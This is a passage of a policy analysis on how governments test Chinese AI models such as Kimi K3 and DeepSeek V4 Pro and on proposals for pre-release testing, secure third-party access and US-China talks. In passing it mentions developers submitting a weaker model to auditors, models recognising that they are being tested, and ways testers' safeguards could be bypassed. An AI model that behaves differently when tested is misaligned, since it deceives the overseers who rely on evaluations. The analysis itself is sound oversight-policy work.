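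Officials have claimed more than CAISI's reports support. In September 2025, for example, Commerce Secretary Lutnick based a warning about foreign AI on CAISI's tests of three models from one Chinese company, which could hardly support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. The joint assessment's two hacking tests likewise provided no basis for the allegation that Moonshot copied Fable 5, because they measured K3's abilities and not how it had acquired them.

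The wording of the V4 Pro report is more careful, though not perfectly consistent. In the key findings, CAISI calls V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it has evaluated. Further down the page, CAISI calls it the most capable Chinese model to date across the fields tested, which is a larger claim because CAISI has not evaluated every Chinese model. CAISI also published a cost comparison that mostly favoured V4 Pro, which an organisation that only wanted to promote American products could have left out.

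CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gave models the same budgets and agent software. It weighted its five fields equally, published the formula behind its estimate, and included margins of error. It also marked a hacking score that it had estimated from only some of the tasks, and disclosed that technical problems had kept one benchmark out of the cost comparison.

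Choosing benchmarks in advance stops a tester from dropping the ones that give unwelcome results, but the choice still affects the result. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points on the hacking benchmark and 33 on abstract reasoning. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks, it was never more than six points behind. If CAISI had committed in advance to testing only science and mathematics, V4 Pro would have looked almost level with GPT-5.5. Giving the five fields equal weight is reasonable, but it would also be reasonable to give more weight to those that matter most for security.

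Outsiders can check much of this because V4 Pro's weights are public, and CAISI's estimate of the lag is within the range that others have found. Being open to outside checks is an advantage of testing after release, because few people outside the developer can repeat CAISI's tests of an unreleased American model.

Repeating a test doesn't reveal results that CAISI never published. CAISI published its K3 assessment despite the reported instruction to stop publishing. There may have been a good reason for the exception, but a department that can choose which results appear could mislead the public without changing any scores. CAISI could reduce this risk by announcing which models it will test, on which benchmarks and by what date it will publish. If a result didn't appear, people outside the government would at least know to ask for it.

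## Proposals to test foreign models before release

Even if CAISI announced its tests in advance, it would still receive Chinese models at the same time as everyone else. Governments could try to get testers earlier access by setting conditions for entry to their markets, agreeing with developers to delay the release of weights, negotiating with each other, or giving the work to a neutral tester. As far as the public record shows, no Western institute has yet received an unreleased Chinese model in any of these ways.

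### Conditions on market access

Just Security's proposed market-access condition does not specify who would do the testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. According to Clark, the body would write the test procedures, help define which models count as frontier, and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis thinks formal rules could follow quickly once the procedures had proved effective.

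The comparison with FINRA also shows a weakness in the plan. A brokerage firm joins FINRA because it otherwise can't do business with the American public, but Moonshot can publish its weights without any American customers. In the voluntary phase, Moonshot would also be giving an unreleased model to a body that its American competitors might help run. Hassabis hopes the American effort will lead to shared international standards, but that would come later.

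Under the proposed Great American AI Act, CAISI would instead run a network of vetted auditors, according to Just Security. These auditors could help CAISI, which has a small budget, cover many more models. A Chinese developer might also prefer an independent firm to a government laboratory, although the firm would still answer to CAISI, which is part of the department that writes the chip rules. The bill's chances are hard to judge. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

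The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties on developers who enter the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a general-purpose model on the market. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks. A free download can count as placing a model on the market, and the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

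But the developer is responsible for these evaluations and doesn't need official approval to launch. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of launch, and generally to bring in independent evaluators. The 20 business days mentioned earlier come from this code.

Judging by SemiAnalysis's findings, European rules have not led Chinese developers to publish much. The Act doesn't require them to publish full results, so they may have reported to the AI Office in confidence. If a developer breaks the rules, the European Commission can fine it and require it to withdraw or recall the model, though a recall would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

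A simple calculation shows why such rules bind hosted services better than free downloads. Let *M* be the profit a developer would earn in the market if its model passed, *p* the chance of passing, and *C* the cost of preparing for the test and delaying the launch. Let *L* be what the developer would lose elsewhere if it failed, for example because another government used the result against it. Submitting the model pays if:

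*pM* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*L*

In a hypothetical example where *M* is $100 million, *p* is 70% and *C* is $20 million, the developer should submit its model as long as *L* is below about $167 million. If it instead gives the weights away and has only $25 million of profit at stake, *pM* is $17.5 million. That is less than the cost of the test, so the developer wouldn't submit the model even if failing did it no harm elsewhere.

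Downloadable models can still earn money in a foreign market, for example through the agreements that Moonshot's K3 licence requires some hosts to sign. A government could forbid its own cloud companies to sign these agreements and stop businesses like DoorDash from using the model, because it can identify and fine these companies. It has little power over a person who downloads the weights to a private machine, and none over most people abroad.

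Exceptions could also weaken a rule. The American companies that wrote to the administration in July asked for continued access to "open models already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards". If lawmakers exempted every model already available, a developer could avoid the test by publishing first. Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the same test to all models, regardless of release date, but companies would then have to stop using a published model until it passed.

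### A longer wait before publishing weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service 11 days before releasing its weights. Under an agreement, a developer could promise to leave a longer gap, give testers proper access during it and name someone to receive their findings. Customers would still be using the hosted model before the tests were finished, but the developer could fix it as reports came in.

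The wait before release has to be long enough to test the model and respond to the results. UK AISI and CAISI took seven days to publish their limited results on K3. The 20 working days in the EU's code are about 28 calendar days.

| Wait before the weights come out | Days left after a 7-day test | Days left after a 28-day test |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (Kimi K3) | 4 | none |
| 12 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 5 | none |
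| 30 days | 23 | 2 |
| 60 days | 53 | 32 |

A thorough test would leave the developer almost no time to act on the results within 30 days. Sixty days might allow some retraining and a second test, but if Moonshot's major releases come about six months apart, the company would spend a third of the time between them waiting.

Waiting to release the weights has some advantages for the developer, because nobody else can sell access to the model until they are out. Moonshot couldn't fully benefit from this in July because it was short of computing capacity, and the November chip rule could make the shortage worse. A company that can't serve its own customers has a strong reason to let other firms host its model as soon as possible.

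An agreement with Moonshot alone might also not last, because if Moonshot kept its promise, it could lose users to a rival that released its models immediately.

Testers would also need a reliable way to report what they find to developers. Moonshot had not answered Agarwal by the time he published his audit of K3. Security researchers often give a software company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it, and model testers could do the same. A developer might have ten days to reply to a serious finding. If it decided to publish the weights without a repair, the testers could warn hosting companies and operators of critical infrastructure before the release date. The two institutes published everything at once when they tested K3, which did little harm because K3 was well behind the American models. But if testers publicly reported a new and dangerous capability, attackers would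 also learn which model to download.

Testers would need the weights, or at least an unfiltered version, during the wait, because the downloadable version may behave worse than the hosted one, as K3's did in Agarwal's audit. They would also need to know that the developer had not changed the model after testing. If they had the weights, they could record a digital fingerprint of the files and compare it with that of the published files. A mismatch would show that the files had changed, but not whether the change fixed a fault or introduced one.

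### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Chinese government can make a Chinese developer delay a model's release for testing, but Western testers can't. Talks between governments may therefore be more useful than an agreement with one company.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced the same two results in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Neither account covers model testing. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using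 the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel might therefore not cover a finding about a model that hasn't yet caused harm.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

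Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump spoke of more cooperation on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The account does not mention testing models. The White House had not released its own version when CNA reported on the meeting shortly afterwards.

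On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to the NPR report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026), nobody explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said the same day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Shenzhen meeting produced no publicly known arrangement to test AI models.

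The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had led the first round, and officials prepared the second within the bilateral trade talks. These arrangements give the dialogue senior backing, but they also make it easier for either side to use testing as leverage over tariffs or chip exports.

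Bessent promised an exchange of practices, not of models. American testers could explain how they build a simulated network, how many attempts they give a model or how they check whether it has recognised a test, all without seeing a Chinese model. Sharing the test questions would reveal more, and a developer could train a model on them. The other government could learn about particular faults from shared results, but its testers would need access to the model to check them.

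Sharing testing methods could still prevent some harm. CAICT, a Chinese government institute, already tests Chinese models, and China's proposed export ban would create more testing work. Better methods would make the tests more reliable, and testing could start during development, well before a foreign tester would arrive. If Chinese testers found something alarming, Beijing could order the developer to keep the weights private.

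The United States might never hear about it, though, and couldn't easily tell a careful Chinese assessment from a careless one. CAISI and CAICT could learn more about each other's work by practising on published models. For example, they could each run the same hacking test on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, then compare scores. Large differences would show them where their methods diverged, and neither would have to reveal an unreleased model. Agreement would show that both could run the test properly, though it wouldn't prove that either side would be honest about a private model.

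Both governments have reason to withhold some testing methods even here, because a method that brings out a model's full hacking ability could help a state's hackers as well as its testers. Each side would probably keep its best techniques to itself and share the ones it had already published or could give up without much harm.

### A neutral tester

Just Security would prefer an international agency, which could test any model before launch, whether hosted or downloadable. Developers would benefit if several countries accepted the same test, because they wouldn't have to open their models to a different tester for each market.

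The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has worked out some of the security arrangements an outside tester would need. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, including some from AI developers. They identify seven risks of outside access. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. Information could leak by accident, an intruder could obtain a tester's login, or a tester could keep access after the work ended.

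Hurel and colleagues then rate the severity of these risks for six types of access, which range from sending prompts to inspecting the model's internals, training data and computing infrastructure. Their main advice is to give testers only the access a particular test needs, and only for as long as the test needs it. They also recommend designing the arrangements as though a breach will happen. The developer is responsible for some measures, the tester for others, and both for the rest.

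RUSI's project, carried out with Google's support, covered only closed models and private testers. It doesn't deal with a government institute testing a foreign model. But a model like Kimi K3 is closed until its developer publishes the weights, so much of the advice would apply to an independent body that tested it before then.

In a secure facility, the developer could load the weights onto machines with no outside connection. The testers would bring their questions, run the tests on those machines and leave with an agreed report. The developer would never see the questions, and the testers couldn't take the weights with them. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar protections for audits, such as letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly.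 They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

Testers would find it harder to confirm that the developer had submitted the model it planned to release. A company could submit a weaker version and launch a stronger one. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Comparing fingerprints would help with a downloadable model, because anyone could check the published files against the tested ones. Outsiders have no similar check on a model that stays on the developer's servers.

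The facility would also need a location, and the obvious neutral ones may be subject to American influence. Singapore, for example, is one of the five countries singled out in the November chip rule, and an international agency would presumably not qualify for the rule's exception for recipients headquartered in the United States. Washington could therefore delay the agency's hardware, and that power might make Beijing doubt the agency's independence.

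Even an agency that both governments trusted might have no power over a launch, just as American outside testers have none. Its members would have to agree in advance on what to do if a model failed, and Washington and Beijing would both hesitate to bind their own companies.

### What each side fears

Developers and governments on both sides have reasons to refuse early access. There are plausible ways to address each concern, but they usually make the test less useful.

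| Fear | Possible answer | What the answer costs |
|---|---|---|
| Testers steal the model's secrets | Let them send prompts only, for a limited time | They can't inspect the internals or retrain the model |
| The developer learns private or classified tests | Use sealed machines or less sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests may miss the worst dangers |
| A government uses the results to justify sanctions | Give the results to the developer alone | Users and defenders get no warning |
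| The tester's own state exploits what the tester learns | Agree on a short list of tests beforehand | Testers miss faults that nobody thought to list |

Theft should worry Moonshot less than it worries OpenAI. A spy who stole K3's weights at its hosted launch would have had them only 11 days before the public did. Moonshot still has training data, methods and future models to protect, but testers don't need access to these to find out whether a finished model can break into a network.

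CAISI has more to lose than Moonshot if CAISI's tests are exposed, and it could hardly take classified questions to Beijing. A foreign model might therefore be tested more narrowly than an American one, as K3 was in July, so finding no problems would be less reassuring.

Chinese companies have good reason to worry about sanctions. During the dispute over how Moonshot trained K3, Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". In November, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese developer that gave CAISI an unreleased model would give evidence to the department that decides which chips it can use. This makes *L* large in the calculation above.

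Testers could reduce *L* by reporting only to the developer, at least at first. But a government that wants to control access to its market has to know whether the model passed, so the testers could tell it only that and send the details to the developer. They could also promise to keep serious findings confidential unless the developer published the weights without fixing the problems. A Chinese developer would have to trust that officials wouldn't learn more than this, and it would trust a neutral body more easily than CAISI.

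The hardest danger to remove is that a tester's own state might exploit a finding, because testers can't forget what they have learned. The US National Security Agency, which already helps pick the American models for early review, also gathers foreign intelligence. If American testers discovered that a Chinese model could exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software, US officials might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it. Chinese testers would face the same temptation with GPT-6 Astra. The tester's head start ends when a downloadable model's weights are released, but a rival state with early access to a closed model could learn things that it couldn't easily learn later.

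China would probably ask for access to American models in return for access to its own, and a general exchange may fail over this demand. The strongest American models are closed, so their developers would be revealing secrets they intend to keep, while many Chinese developers would be showing what they were about to publish. The White House reportedly wanted even Britain to wait for access in September, and it is very unlikely to let a Chinese institute have American models before release.

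The two countries could avoid much of this imbalance by exchanging only models whose developers already plan to publish the weights. American companies such as Nvidia and Google release models this way too. Each side might let the other's testers, or a neutral body, examine such a model 60 days before publication. Each would risk revealing few secrets beyond those it was about to publish, and the tests would cover the models whose faults are hardest to fix after release. The exchange would exclude OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models, and any Chinese model whose developer decided to keep it closed.
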